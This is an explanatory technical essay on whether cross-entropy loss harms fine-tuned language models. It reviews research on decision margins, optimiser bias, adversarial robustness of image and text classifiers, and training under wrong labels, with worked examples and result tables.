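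Shamir assumes that the classes do not overlap. If they do, a wide margin on the training set can even be harmful. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied labels that are partly random given the features, as with a review that 70% of readers would call positive. With more features than examples, a linear classifier can fit every training label, including a negative label on such a review.

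In their simulation, with 2,000 features and 1,000 examples, the error on new data was lowest partway through training and rose as the classifier began to fit every label. They also proved that, for a broad class of such problems, any classifier that fits all the training labels needs exponentially many examples to come close to the best possible error, while gradient descent stopped at the right time needs only polynomially many.

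This result is relevant to few-shot fine-tuning, which also has more features than examples, but its proof assumes normally distributed features and a stopping time chosen with knowledge of the true weights. Together, the two theorems suggest that continuing to train should help on tasks with clear-cut labels and may hurt on tasks with ambiguous ones.

### Adam and an encoder that moves

Soudry and colleagues' theorem assumes fixed features, no weight decay, plain gradient descent on the whole training set, and a boundary that passes through the origin. Adding an intercept (a constant added to the score) changes the limit, because the intercept then counts as part of the length of d. The resulting margin can be much smaller than the largest possible one when the features occupy only a few dimensions, which matters for adversarial examples. Weight decay stops the weights from growing without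 limit, so training settles on a boundary that generally doesn't have the largest margin.

Adam tends towards a different boundary. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proves that on fixed features, with a decaying learning rate, Adam also approaches a largest margin, but this margin is the gap divided by the largest absolute weight in d rather than by the length of d.

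Suppose the only positive text has features (3, 1) and the only negative one has (−3, −1). Gradient descent ends with weights in the ratio 3 to 1, the same as the features. Adam ends with equal weights, because it in effect limits only the size of the largest weight, and raising the smaller one to match separates the texts' scores further. The ordinary margin is then 2.83 instead of 3.16. Adam may therefore put more weight on features that carry little information, which could matter when fitting 1,024 weights to 20 texts.

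Adam approaches its own limit faster. When the learning rate falls as 1/√t, the shortfall shrinks as t^(−1/4), which is 0.18 after a thousand updates and 0.03 after a million, again ignoring constant factors. The proof omits the tiny constant that Adam adds to its denominators. With it, Adam would eventually behave like gradient descent, though real runs rarely last long enough for this to matter.

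These results apply to updates that use the whole training set. According to *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025), when Adam processes one example at a time, it can reach the ordinary largest margin on some datasets and its usual margin on others. Fine-tuning usually uses batches of 16 or 32, so theory does not establish which margin it favours.

Proofs for networks whose features also change are weaker. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend the result for Adam to networks in which multiplying every weight by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. They prove that if the direction of the weights converges and the margin stays above zero, that direction meets necessary conditions for the largest margin.

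Meeting those conditions does not guarantee the largest margin. Vardi (2022) points out in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that a solution that meets them may not even have the largest margin among nearby solutions. The margin in these proofs also depends on the size of all the network's weights, so it is not the distance from a text's features to the boundary. Vardi adds that it is unclear whether the known margin bounds for neural networks are tight enough to explain results with realistic amounts of data.

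BERT does not meet the scaling condition, partly because it has residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) shows that the margin rises almost steadily in networks with residual connections. The result applies only to gradient descent, and only once the network separates the training data strongly enough. Neither theorem covers fine-tuning BERT with Adam.

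A rough calculation shows that ordinary fine-tuning is also too short for the head to move far. With bias correction, Adam moves a weight by at most about the learning rate in one update. In a three-pass run on RTE with a peak rate of 0.00002, the learning rates of all 234 updates add up to about 0.0023. The head's starting weights have a typical size of 0.02, so the direction of d can turn by only about 10 degrees. The encoder must therefore do most of the fitting, by moving the features to suit a nearly random head.

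Soudry and colleagues proved their theorem for almost the reverse setting, where the features stay fixed and the head turns. Mosbach and colleagues recommend 20 passes over the training data. With their batch size of 16, half the size assumed above, that makes about 3,100 updates on RTE. The learning rates over those updates add up to about 0.03, enough for the head to turn in any direction. Longer training could therefore improve the boundary even if it never comes near the theorem's limit.

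### The two papers behind the charge

The two papers usually cited for poor generalisation under cross-entropy are about changing the loss to enlarge the margin. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2016), in *Large-Margin Softmax Loss for Convolutional Neural Networks*, argued that cross-entropy does not explicitly encourage the features of one class to lie close together and far from the other classes. They started from the fact that a logit depends on an angle:

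z_k = ‖w_k‖ · ‖h‖ · cos θ_k

where θ_k is the angle between the features and the head's row for class k. For the correct class only, they replaced cos θ with cos(mθ), where m is a whole number such as 2, 3 or 4. (For large angles, they used a different function that keeps falling.)

Suppose the two rows of the head have the same length and are 90 degrees apart. Ordinary cross-entropy puts the boundary 45 degrees from each row. With m = 2, the correct class scores higher during training only if the features lie within 30 degrees of its row, which leaves an empty zone 30 degrees wide between the classes. With m = 4, the limit is 18 degrees and the zone is 54 degrees wide.

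The researchers trained image networks from random weights on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives test error in per cent. The hinge loss is the classic large-margin loss, which falls to zero for an example once its gap is large enough.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Hinge loss | Large-margin softmax, m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
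| CIFAR-10 | 9.05 | 9.91 | 7.58 |
| CIFAR-10 with shifted and mirrored copies | 6.50 | 6.96 | 5.92 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32.74 | 32.90 | 29.53 |

With 490,000 training photographs, the new loss raised accuracy on a face-matching test from 96.5% to 98.7%. The gains are consistent, but Liu and colleagues did not report the spread between runs. The hinge loss did worse than cross-entropy on every dataset, so designing a loss for large margins does not guarantee better generalisation. The new loss may help partly because it makes the training task harder, which Liu and colleagues suggest limits overfitting.

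Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, dealt with a narrower problem, datasets in which some classes have far fewer examples than others. They cited the theorem of Soudry and colleagues and accepted that cross-entropy without weight decay leads to the largest margin. Their objection was that this treats all classes alike, when a class with few examples needs a wider margin. For two classes with n_1 and n_2 examples, they minimised a bound on the error that is proportional to

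1 / (γ_1 √n_1) + 1 / (γ_2 √n_2)

where γ_1 and γ_2 are the margins on the two sides. Moving the boundary towards one class gives the other more room, so the sum γ_1 + γ_2 is fixed. The bound is lowest when each margin is proportional to 1/n^(1/4). With 5,000 examples of one class and 50 of the other, the rare class should get about three times the margin.

To achieve this, the new loss subtracts Δ_y = C / n_y^(1/4) from the correct logit before the softmax, where C is a constant to tune:

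ℓ = −log [ exp(z_y − Δ_y) / (exp(z_y − Δ_y) + Σ_{k≠y} exp(z_k)) ]

They also scaled the features and the rows of the head to length 1 so that the network couldn't cancel out Δ_y by enlarging its weights.

On a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, the new loss lowered the error from 29.6% to 26.7%. Also giving the rare classes extra weight late in training lowered it to 23.0%. With the same late re-weighting, using one margin for all classes gave an error of 24.9%, so unequal margins accounted for about 2 points of the improvement. On iNaturalist 2018, which has 437,513 photographs of 8,142 species, the new loss alone cut the error from 42.9% to 35.4%, re-weighting alone cut it to 36.3%, and the two together cut it to 32.0%.

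Cao and colleagues also ran one experiment on text. They removed 90% of the negative reviews from a set of film reviews and trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. The average error over the two classes fell from 36.8% with cross-entropy to 17.8% with the new loss and re-weighting late in training. Re-weighted cross-entropy gave 23.7%, so most of the gain did not require a new margin.

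In a balanced few-shot dataset, the formula gives every class the same margin, so the paper's main idea has no effect. If a random draw gives 14 positive and 6 negative texts, the ideal margins differ by only about 24%. Neither paper fine-tuned a pre-trained model or tested training sets of 20 to 1,000 examples, so their gains do not show that poor margins explain why few-shot fine-tuning fails.

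### Margins in fine-tuned language models

*DirectProbe* (2021) groups BERT's representations of examples with the same label into clusters and measures the smallest distance between clusters with different labels. Across the layers of the smaller BERT, this distance rose and fell with the accuracy of the best classifier trained on the features. This fits the idea that wider separation helps, although the relation was not linear.

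After fine-tuning on five tasks, the two with the smallest distances, 0.77 and 1.08, had the highest accuracies, 96.0% and 94.8%. The task with the largest distance, 4.73, reached only 90.0%. But the tasks differ in difficulty, so a raw distance is a weak guide to how well a model will do on a new task.

*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) tracks the distances between clusters during fine-tuning. To measure the distance between two clusters, it fits a linear support vector machine, a classifier designed to find the largest margin, and doubles that margin.

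Both measurements describe how much room the features leave for a boundary, not where the fine-tuned head puts it. A model's features could be well separated while its boundary still runs close to one class. To test the criticism of cross-entropy, researchers would need to compare the head's margin with the largest one available on the same features, and repeat this for models fine-tuned with other losses.

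## Adversarial examples

Gunel and colleagues cited two papers to support the claim that cross-entropy leaves models vulnerable to adversarial examples. Both papers study image classifiers and attribute the vulnerability to small margins. When a decision boundary runs close to the training examples, a small change to an input can move that input across the boundary.

### How a constant term can shrink the margin

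Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, start from the largest-margin theorem, which covers boundaries that pass through the origin. Adding a constant b to the score lets the boundary lie anywhere. Appending a 1 to every feature vector x makes b an ordinary weight:

w · x + b = (w, b) · (x, 1)

The boundary now passes through the origin of a space with one extra dimension, where the theorem applies. Training therefore maximises the margin in that space, which means keeping w and b small together. The margin in the original space depends only on the length of w, so it can end up far below the best possible.

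This can happen when the training points share some coordinates. Suppose that in certain perpendicular directions, numbered k, every point of both classes has the same coordinate Δ_k. The points then lie in a flat subspace with fewer dimensions than the feature space, usually shifted away from the origin. Let γ be the largest possible margin and B the constant that training approaches, scaled so that the closest scores from opposite classes differ by 2. Nar and colleagues prove that

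margin ≤ 1 / √(1/γ² + B² · Σ_k Δ_k²)

If B is zero or every Δ_k is zero, the bound is γ. Otherwise the margin falls below γ, and falls further as the product of B² and the sum grows.

Take one positive point at (11, 1) and one negative point at (9, 1). The best boundary is the vertical line halfway between them, with a margin of 1. Cross-entropy instead approaches the smallest value of w₁² + w₂² + b² that satisfies

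11w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ 1 and 9w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ −1

Subtracting one condition from the other gives w₁ ≥ 1. With w₁ = 1, the sum w₂ + b must equal −10, and splitting it equally minimises w₂² + b². The weights are therefore (1, −5) and the constant is −5. The two scores are 11 − 5 − 5 = 1 and 9 − 5 − 5 = −1, as required. The margin is 1/√(1 + 25) = 0.196, about a fifth of the best margin, and the bound gives the same value with γ = 1, B = −5 and Δ = 1.

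In the enlarged space, the cross-entropy boundary has a larger margin than the vertical line, 1/√51 ≈ 0.14 against 1/√101 ≈ 0.10. In the original space, the cross-entropy boundary still passes halfway between the points but is tilted 79 degrees from the vertical, so moving the positive point from (11, 1) to (10.96, 1.20) is enough to cross it. Nearly all of that change is in the second coordinate, which was identical for both classes in training.

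The damage depends on where the points lie. The next table keeps the first coordinates at 11 and 9 and changes the second.

| Second coordinate of both points | Weights | Constant | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | −10 | 1.00 |
| 1 | (1, −5) | −5 | 0.20 |
| 10 | (1, −0.99) | −0.10 | 0.71 |

When the second coordinate is 10, a small weight on it has the same effect as a large constant, so the boundary tilts less. A larger sum of Δ_k² also shrinks B, so it does not always mean a smaller margin. For this pair of points, a second coordinate of 1 is the worst case.

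Subtracting the average of the two points from each also fixes the poor margin. The points become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and cross-entropy then approaches the full margin of 1. The problem comes from combining cross-entropy with uncentred features, so changing the loss or centring the features would solve it.

With few labels, the theorem's condition on shared coordinates always holds. Twenty texts with 1,024 features lie in a subspace of at most 19 dimensions, so their coordinates are identical in at least 1,005 directions. The harm depends on B, which nobody seems to have measured for a fine-tuned language model. The BERT head described earlier has no constant, which would make the example worse, with weights of (1, −10) and a margin of 0.10. But these are limits of very long training on fixed features, and ordinary fine-tuning stops far short of them.

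### Are real features like this?

Nar and colleagues argue that trained networks often produce features with few effective dimensions. They prove that if the layer before the classifier is linear and its weights start at zero, gradient descent leaves the features on a single line through the origin. They also trained a four-layer network, with non-linear layers and ordinary random starting weights, to tell planes from horses in CIFAR-10. Its 84-dimensional features lay in a two-dimensional subspace when they trained with momentum, a standard variant of gradient descent. With Adam, or with a common technique that rescales each layer's values, 20 dimensions held almost all the variation.

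This evidence covers only half of the condition. A direction in which every feature is zero adds nothing to the sum in the bound, so features on a line through the origin lose no margin. The bound falls only if the subspace is also shifted away from the origin and B is not zero. Nar and colleagues did not report the shift or B for their network.

An appendix extends the argument to networks with a squashing function, such as tanh, just before the last linear layer. If training continues long after the network classifies every example correctly, the features again approach a single line. BERT's pooling layer, which produces the summary vector, also uses tanh, but after its linear layer and directly before the head, so the appendix does not quite describe BERT. No study appears to have tested the theory on BERT.

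### Training for a margin directly

Nar and colleagues propose a loss on the differences between classes. For positive points x_i and negative points y_j it is

Σ_i Σ_j log(1 + exp(−w · (x_i − y_j)))

This loss applies the cross-entropy formula to differences between pairs of points instead of to single points. A coordinate with the same value in every point cancels in these differences, so it cannot tilt the boundary. In the example, the only difference is (2, 0), so w stays horizontal. The constant is set afterwards, midway between the closest scores, which gives −10. For a linear classifier, gradient descent on this loss provably approaches the largest margin.

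This loss did not give neural networks a large margin in the input space, because a network can separate its features widely and still react strongly to tiny changes in its input. Nar and colleagues therefore switched to a squared error that pushes each difference in score towards 1. On images of planes and horses, the network trained this way reached 94.65% test accuracy, compared with 93.65% for cross-entropy. Two standard attacks easily found adversarial examples for the cross-entropy network, but failed on most images for the squared-error network unless they changed the images a lot.

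That result comes from one network and one pair of classes, and the new loss differs from cross-entropy in using both pairs and squared error. Nar and colleagues wrote that poor margins are not unique to cross-entropy and that other well-known losses would probably fail too.

The second paper that Gunel and colleagues cited has broader experiments. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, approximate the distance from an input to the boundary between the correct class y and another class i as

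distance ≈ (z_y − z_i) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_i‖

The numerator is the gap between the two logits, and the denominator is how fast that gap can change as the input changes. If the correct class leads by 2 and the gap changes by at most 4 per unit of movement, the boundary is about 0.5 away. The new loss penalises an example when this distance is below a target. Elsayed and colleagues applied it to the input, the output and several layers in between, and tried three ways of measuring distance.

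They reported these gains over cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, with a 58-layer network:

| Test | Gain in accuracy | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images | about 14 points | attack images made against a different network, trained with cross-entropy |
| Wrong training labels | 4 to 10 points | up to 80% of labels wrong |
| Few training images | 2.5 points | 1% or 5% of the data, roughly 450 or 2,250 images |

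The attack behind the first gain is fairly weak because it was not aimed at the network under test. Under a one-step attack aimed at the network itself, accuracy on ImageNet was 44% for the new loss and 33% for cross-entropy. The version that measured distance by adding up the changes to all pixels gave the gains in the first and last rows, while the other two versions gave the gains with wrong labels, so a user would have to know which version to choose.

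The few-image result is closest to few-shot fine-tuning. On handwritten digits, with 68 training images, the gain was about 3.7 points. However, these networks started from random weights rather than pre-trained ones. The loss also kept a cross-entropy term with a small weight, because this sped up training. The experiments therefore show that a margin penalty helps image networks, but they don't show that removing cross-entropy helps.

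### Did the gains survive stronger attacks?

A defence can seem to work only because the attack used to test it was badly suited to it. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) argued in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* that softmax is at fault because the loss depends only on the gaps between logits, so training can lower it by spreading the features more thinly through the space. They replaced cross-entropy with half the squared distance between an example's features and a fixed centre for its class, so that examples of one class would cluster tightly.

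They tested the new loss on CIFAR-10 with an attack adapted to it, which could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. Accuracy under attack was 24.8%, compared with 3.6% for cross-entropy, and accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then re-evaluated the defence in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), using a stronger attack under the same pixel limit, and accuracy fell below 0.5%.

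They also weakened the other twelve defences they examined, including several from leading conferences. They concluded that a claim of robustness should be tested with a strong attack designed for that defence, not that such techniques are worthless. The thirteen defences did not include the losses of Nar and colleagues or of Elsayed and colleagues, so it is unclear how much of those losses' advantage would remain under such attacks.

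Pang and colleagues also trained a network with cross-entropy on adversarial images. Its accuracy under the same attack was 47.8%, nearly twice what the new loss achieved alone, but it lost about 9 points of accuracy on ordinary images. A network trained with cross-entropy can therefore become more robust if the training data include the right examples.

### Adversarial examples in text

Words can't be changed by invisibly small amounts as pixels can, so attacks on text swap words for near-synonyms, add typos, rephrase sentences or insert distracting ones. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which finds the words that matter most to the prediction and replaces them with synonyms. It successfully attacked BERT as well as older networks.

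An adversarial example should mean the same as the original text, but often it does not. One successful attack on BERT changed "half-baked" to "warm" in a film review, which might well change a human reader's verdict too. In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) checked four word-swapping methods with human judges and estimated that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve the meaning. They concluded that BERT is much more robust than the attacks suggest.

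Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built *Adversarial GLUE* to avoid this problem. They applied 14 attack methods to five GLUE tasks, filtered the automatically generated examples, and had five people label each one that remained. They kept an example only if at least four of the five chose the original label. The two stages removed about 90% of the automatic examples. The paper's detailed analysis shows that the filter removed 60% to 80% because they fooled only some of the models or changed too many words, and that human labelling removed 50% to 70% of the rest. Its summary, however, attributes the losses to changed meanings and confused readers.

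The table compares average scores on ordinary GLUE and on the adversarial version.

| Model | GLUE | Adversarial GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 85.8 | 33.7 |
| BERT-large with SMART | 85.7 | 30.3 |
| ELECTRA-large | 93.2 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| RoBERTa-large with SMART | 92.6 | 53.7 |
| T5-large | 90.4 | 56.8 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 91.9 | 59.2 |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.7 | 60.9 |

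The lowest scores partly reflect how the team chose the examples. They generated the automatic attacks against BERT and RoBERTa models and kept only those that fooled all of them, so BERT and RoBERTa were bound to score badly. ELECTRA was not used in the selection and still lost more than 50 points.

Cross-entropy is the usual fine-tuning loss for all these models, yet their adversarial scores differ by up to 27 points, so the choice of pre-trained model matters. SMART, which adds a penalty for changing the prediction when the input's word vectors change slightly, raised RoBERTa's score by 3.5 points and lowered BERT's by 3.4. Training against such small changes may not prepare a model for whole new words.

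### Changing only the loss on text

The cleanest tests change only the loss and keep the model and data the same. In *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT with 45% label smoothing, compared with the 10% used on ImageNet. With two classes, this loss is lowest when the correct logit is only 1.24 above the other. Accuracy on ordinary SST-2 reviews stayed at 92%, while a smaller share of attacks succeeded.

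| Attack on BERT, SST-2 | Ordinary labels | Smoothed labels |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 96.4% | 88.9% |
| BAE (swaps in words that a language model suggests) | 57.1% | 53.4% |
| SemAttack (also uses the model's gradients) | 86.4% | 54.1% |

The gain varied by task. On SNLI, TextFooler succeeded 96.5% of the time without smoothing and 96.2% with it.

Even these gains may be partly an illusion, because attacks search for words that change the model's confidence, and smoothing alters that confidence. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) enlarged the logits of a DeBERTa model that classified film reviews. This changes no prediction, but accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 17.8% to 54.4%. It returned to 17.8% when they corrected the confidence scale before attacking. Yang and colleagues' study came before this check.

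Raina and colleagues then looked for a change to the loss that would pass their own test. During training they divided the logits by 200 before the softmax, so the logits had to be much further apart to lower the loss. After the correction, accuracy under TextFooler was 26.8%, compared with 18.8% for ordinary cross-entropy. The gains over four attacks ranged from 3 to 14 points, and accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by 1 point. Since both models used the same data and training procedure, this is probably the best evidence that the form of the loss affects robustness in text. The effect is modest, because the improved model still misclassified more than 60% of the reviews under every attack.

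Similar methods look far better without this check on the confidence scale. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) also trained a DeBERTa model on these film reviews, dividing the logits by 10. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 9.9% to 47.8%, a gain of 38 points, compared with the 8 that Raina and colleagues found. The two studies used different divisors and slightly different models, but Wang and Lin did not report correcting the confidence scale, so much of their gain may be illusory. In their test, label smoothing gained 7.5 points, while Flooding-X, which stops the training loss from falling below a set level, made the model slightly less robust.

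Other studies change too much at once to settle the question. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) combines a second loss with examples made by an attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) keeps softmax cross-entropy as its base loss and adds penalties and perturbed inputs.

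All the text experiments that varied the loss used thousands of labelled examples. Wang and Lin's smallest training set had 3,668. No study up to 2026 appears to have compared how different losses affect the adversarial robustness of a language model fine-tuned with 20 to 1,000 labels. A fair comparison would need attacks suited to each loss, human checks on the altered texts, and several seeds per loss.

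## Wrong labels

Cross-entropy is sensitive to wrong labels because its gradient is largest for labels to which the model assigns low probability. The gradient on the labelled class's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that label. If someone mislabels a positive review as negative and the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.01, the review's gradient is as large as those of 99 well-learned examples with p = 0.99 combined. A correctly labelled but unusual review gets the same large gradient, which is useful when the labels are clean because training then concentrates on what the model has not yet learned.

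Single examples can pull strongly on the model without doing harm. Suppose 100 positive reviews look alike to the model and 30 of them have the wrong label. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probability matches the frequency of the label, so training settles at 0.7 for "positive", and the model still predicts "positive" for all 100. The harm starts when the model uses the individual wording of the 30 reviews to fit each wrong label separately, which is called memorisation.

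### Losses that tolerate random errors

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, looked for losses whose best classifier stays the same when some labels are randomly wrong. They considered uniform noise, which has probability η of changing each label to one of the other k − 1 classes, all equally likely. Their condition is symmetry, which means that for any prediction, the losses for all k possible labels add up to the same constant C.

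The proof is short. If ℓ is the loss on the true label, the losses on the other labels add up to C − ℓ, so the expected loss under noise is

(1 − η) · ℓ + η/(k − 1) · (C − ℓ) = constant + (1 − ηk/(k − 1)) · ℓ

If η is below (k − 1)/k, the factor in front of ℓ is positive, so the classifier with the lowest clean loss also has the lowest noisy loss. The limit is 50% wrong labels with two classes and 90% with ten.

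Mean absolute error meets the condition. It sums the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the label (1 for the labelled class, 0 for the others), which gives 2 − 2p, where p is the predicted probability of the labelled class. Over all k possible labels, these losses always sum to 2k − 2. For cross-entropy with two classes, the sum is 1.39 when the model predicts (0.5, 0.5) and 4.62 when it predicts (0.99, 0.01), and it has no upper limit. Wrong labels can therefore change which model has the lowest cross-entropy. With 30% of labels flipped, a model that always gives the true class 0.99 has an average cross-entropy of 1.39, while one that gives it 0.7 has 0.61. The confident model still has the lower mean absolute error, at 0.61 compared with 0.84.

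The theorem is about expected loss, which assumes unlimited data. With two classes and 30% noise, the factor in front of ℓ is 0.4, so noise shrinks differences in expected loss between classifiers to 40% of their size, and sampling error in a small dataset can easily hide them. For noise that depends on the class, Ghosh and colleagues also require that the lowest expected loss on clean labels is zero and that the correct label remains more likely than any particular wrong one.

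They trained networks from random weights on images and text and averaged six runs. The table gives test accuracy on three text datasets.

| Dataset | Loss | Clean labels | Moderate noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews, 2 classes (15%, 30% noise) | Cross-entropy | 88.1 | 77.3 | 64.7 |
| | Absolute error | 88.1 | 85.0 | 73.5 |
| Reuters newswire, 46 classes (30%, 60%) | Cross-entropy | 78.4 | 69.1 | 46.7 |
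| | Absolute error | 80.8 | 75.5 | 63.6 |
| RCV1 news, 50 classes (30%, 60%) | Cross-entropy | 91.3 | 87.4 | 79.1 |
| | Absolute error | 87.3 | 86.9 | 86.4 |

Absolute error lost less accuracy on all three, but on RCV1 it started four points lower. Ghosh and colleagues warned that it trains slowly because its gradient becomes small. If p is the probability the model gives the label, the gradient with respect to that label's logit has size p(1 − p), ignoring a factor of 2, which is about 0.01 at p = 0.01. This protects the model from wrong labels, but it also means the model hardly learns from examples it gets badly wrong. With 100 classes, a new network gives every label a probability of about 0.01, so each example's gradient starts at about a hundredth of its size under cross-entropy. With two classes it starts at 0.25 instead of 0.5, a much smaller reduction.

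### A dial between the two losses

Gunel and colleagues based this part of their criticism partly on Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*. Zhang and Sabuncu showed how badly absolute error can train. On CIFAR-100, with clean labels, it reached 38.3% accuracy at best in 2,000 passes through the data, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven. They proposed a loss in between:

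ℓ = (1 − p^q) / q

Here q is a setting between 0 and 1 (not the label q_k of the earlier gradient formula). As q approaches 0, the loss becomes cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it is half the absolute error. The pull of this loss is p^q · (1 − p), which is p^q times the pull of cross-entropy.

| Probability of the label | Cross-entropy | q = 0.7 | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
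| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The three losses treat well-learned examples almost identically but differ on those with implausible labels. At q = 0.7, the gradient with respect to p is about four times as large at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.99, compared with 99 times under cross-entropy. Zhang and Sabuncu also tried a truncated version that is flat below p = 0.5, so implausible labels contribute no gradient. Truncating early in training would discard nearly all the examples, so they first trained on all the data and began dropping examples after 40 or 80 passes.

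They trained a 34-layer image network five times per setting and kept the weights from the training pass with the best accuracy on noisy validation data. The table gives accuracy on clean test images after training with uniform label noise.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, 20% noise | 40% | 80% | CIFAR-100, 20% noise | 40% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 87.0 | 81.9 | 53.8 | 58.7 | 48.2 | 18.1 |
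| q = 0.7 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 64.1 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 29.2 |
| q = 0.7, truncated | 89.7 | 87.6 | 67.9 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 29.6 |
| Absolute error | 83.7 | 67.0 | 38.6 | 15.8 | 9.0 | 3.8 |

Absolute error did worst here, but Ghosh and colleagues found that it beat cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network (70.1% against 56.0% accuracy at 30% label noise). Using the model from the best epoch probably explains part of the reversal, because with cross-entropy that model has not yet memorised many of the wrong labels.

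The gains are less reliable when the errors follow a pattern. Zhang and Sabuncu also swapped labels between similar classes, such as cats and dogs. When 40% of the labels in the affected CIFAR-10 classes were wrong, cross-entropy scored 80.1% and the q = 0.7 loss 76.7%, though the truncated version reached 82.3%. They suggest that the network may have become confident in the wrong labels, and a loss that only discounts implausible labels can't help there. They expect their method to work when the model's probabilities separate right labels from wrong ones, which they say they often do with large datasets.

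Generalized cross-entropy can also leave a model undertrained on tasks with many classes. In *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the softmax, which makes the loss non-convex in the logits, so its gradient can shrink even where the model is badly wrong. They replace the softmax with a function that depends on the parameter q, which makes the loss convex.

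For two classes and q = 0.7, their formulas give a pull of 0.80 at p = 0.01 and 0.20 at p = 0.99. The pull at p = 0.01 is 20 times as strong as in Zhang and Sabuncu's version, but the ratio between the two pulls is still four to one. Wrong labels therefore gain no relative weight, and the model can still learn from examples it gets wrong.

On CIFAR-100 with 20% label noise, the newer version scored 58.9%, the older one 56.7% and cross-entropy 52.5%. At 40% noise, they scored 52.7%, 51.4% and 42.3%. The two versions tied on CIFAR-10, and the older one was a point better under noise on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes). The newer version's probabilities were usually better calibrated under noise, and it did clearly better on WebVision, a set of web photographs with real labelling errors.

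*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a method for making any multi-class loss symmetric and applies it to Zhang and Sabuncu's loss, with promising results. But these gains, like those of Elsayed and colleagues' margin loss, come from image networks, not pre-trained language models.

### BERT mostly ignores random errors

Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned the smaller BERT with ordinary cross-entropy after randomly changing up to half of the labels. The task was named entity recognition, which means marking the names of people, places and organisations in a text. BERT first learned the general pattern, and its training and validation scores rose quickly. Both scores then stayed flat for several passes through the data, while the model kept predicting the right class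 for mislabelled words. It memorised the wrong labels only after that, and its validation score fell.

With 30% wrong labels, the validation score in the flat phase was only 0.9% lower than with clean labels. Clustering the examples into two groups by loss identified the wrong labels with an F1 score above 90%. RoBERTa and DeBERTa behaved similarly. The same network without pre-training had no flat phase, and neither did a pre-trained image network, which began memorising at once. Pre-training therefore seems to provide most of the protection, and a robust loss adds little as long as training stops before the model memorises the wrong labels.

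The same behaviour hurts BERT when a class is rare. Tänzer and colleagues kept only a few of the training sentences that contained a particular class, such as locations, and left the rest of the training set unchanged. BERT needed about 25 of these sentences before it predicted the class at all and about 100 before its score levelled off. On a biomedical dataset it needed nearly 50 to start predicting the class. It still fitted the rare examples in training, often early, but did not generalise from them. Tänzer and colleagues got much better results on rare classes by averaging the features of each class's examples and assigning new words to the class with the nearest average. These classes were rare within a large dataset, so the thresholds do not apply directly to a balanced set of 20 texts.

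Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, extended the test to text classification. They chose the stopping point on noisy validation data, since people with noisy labels rarely have clean ones available for validation. On AG News, a topic-sorting task with four classes, BERT's accuracy fell by only about 10 points under 70% uniform noise. The small drop is less surprising given that the correct label still appeared 30% of the time and each wrong one only 23%.

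They compared plain BERT with four remedies. Two adjust the predictions using known or learned rates for each kind of labelling error, one trains two networks that pick low-loss examples for each other, and the last is label smoothing. Even though two of the methods were given the true error rates, the best remedy beat plain BERT by less than 4 points under random noise, and some did worse. They did not test the losses of Ghosh and colleagues or Zhang and Sabuncu.

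### Errors with a pattern

Most real labelling errors are not random. Zhu and colleagues also used news headlines in Hausa and Yorùbá that were labelled by simple rules. One rule used a list of African countries and their capitals to find headlines for the class "Africa". It could repeatedly mislabel health stories that mention Nairobi, for example. If 80% of such stories carry the label "Africa", the errors no longer cancel out, and training settles at a probability of 0.8 for the wrong class.

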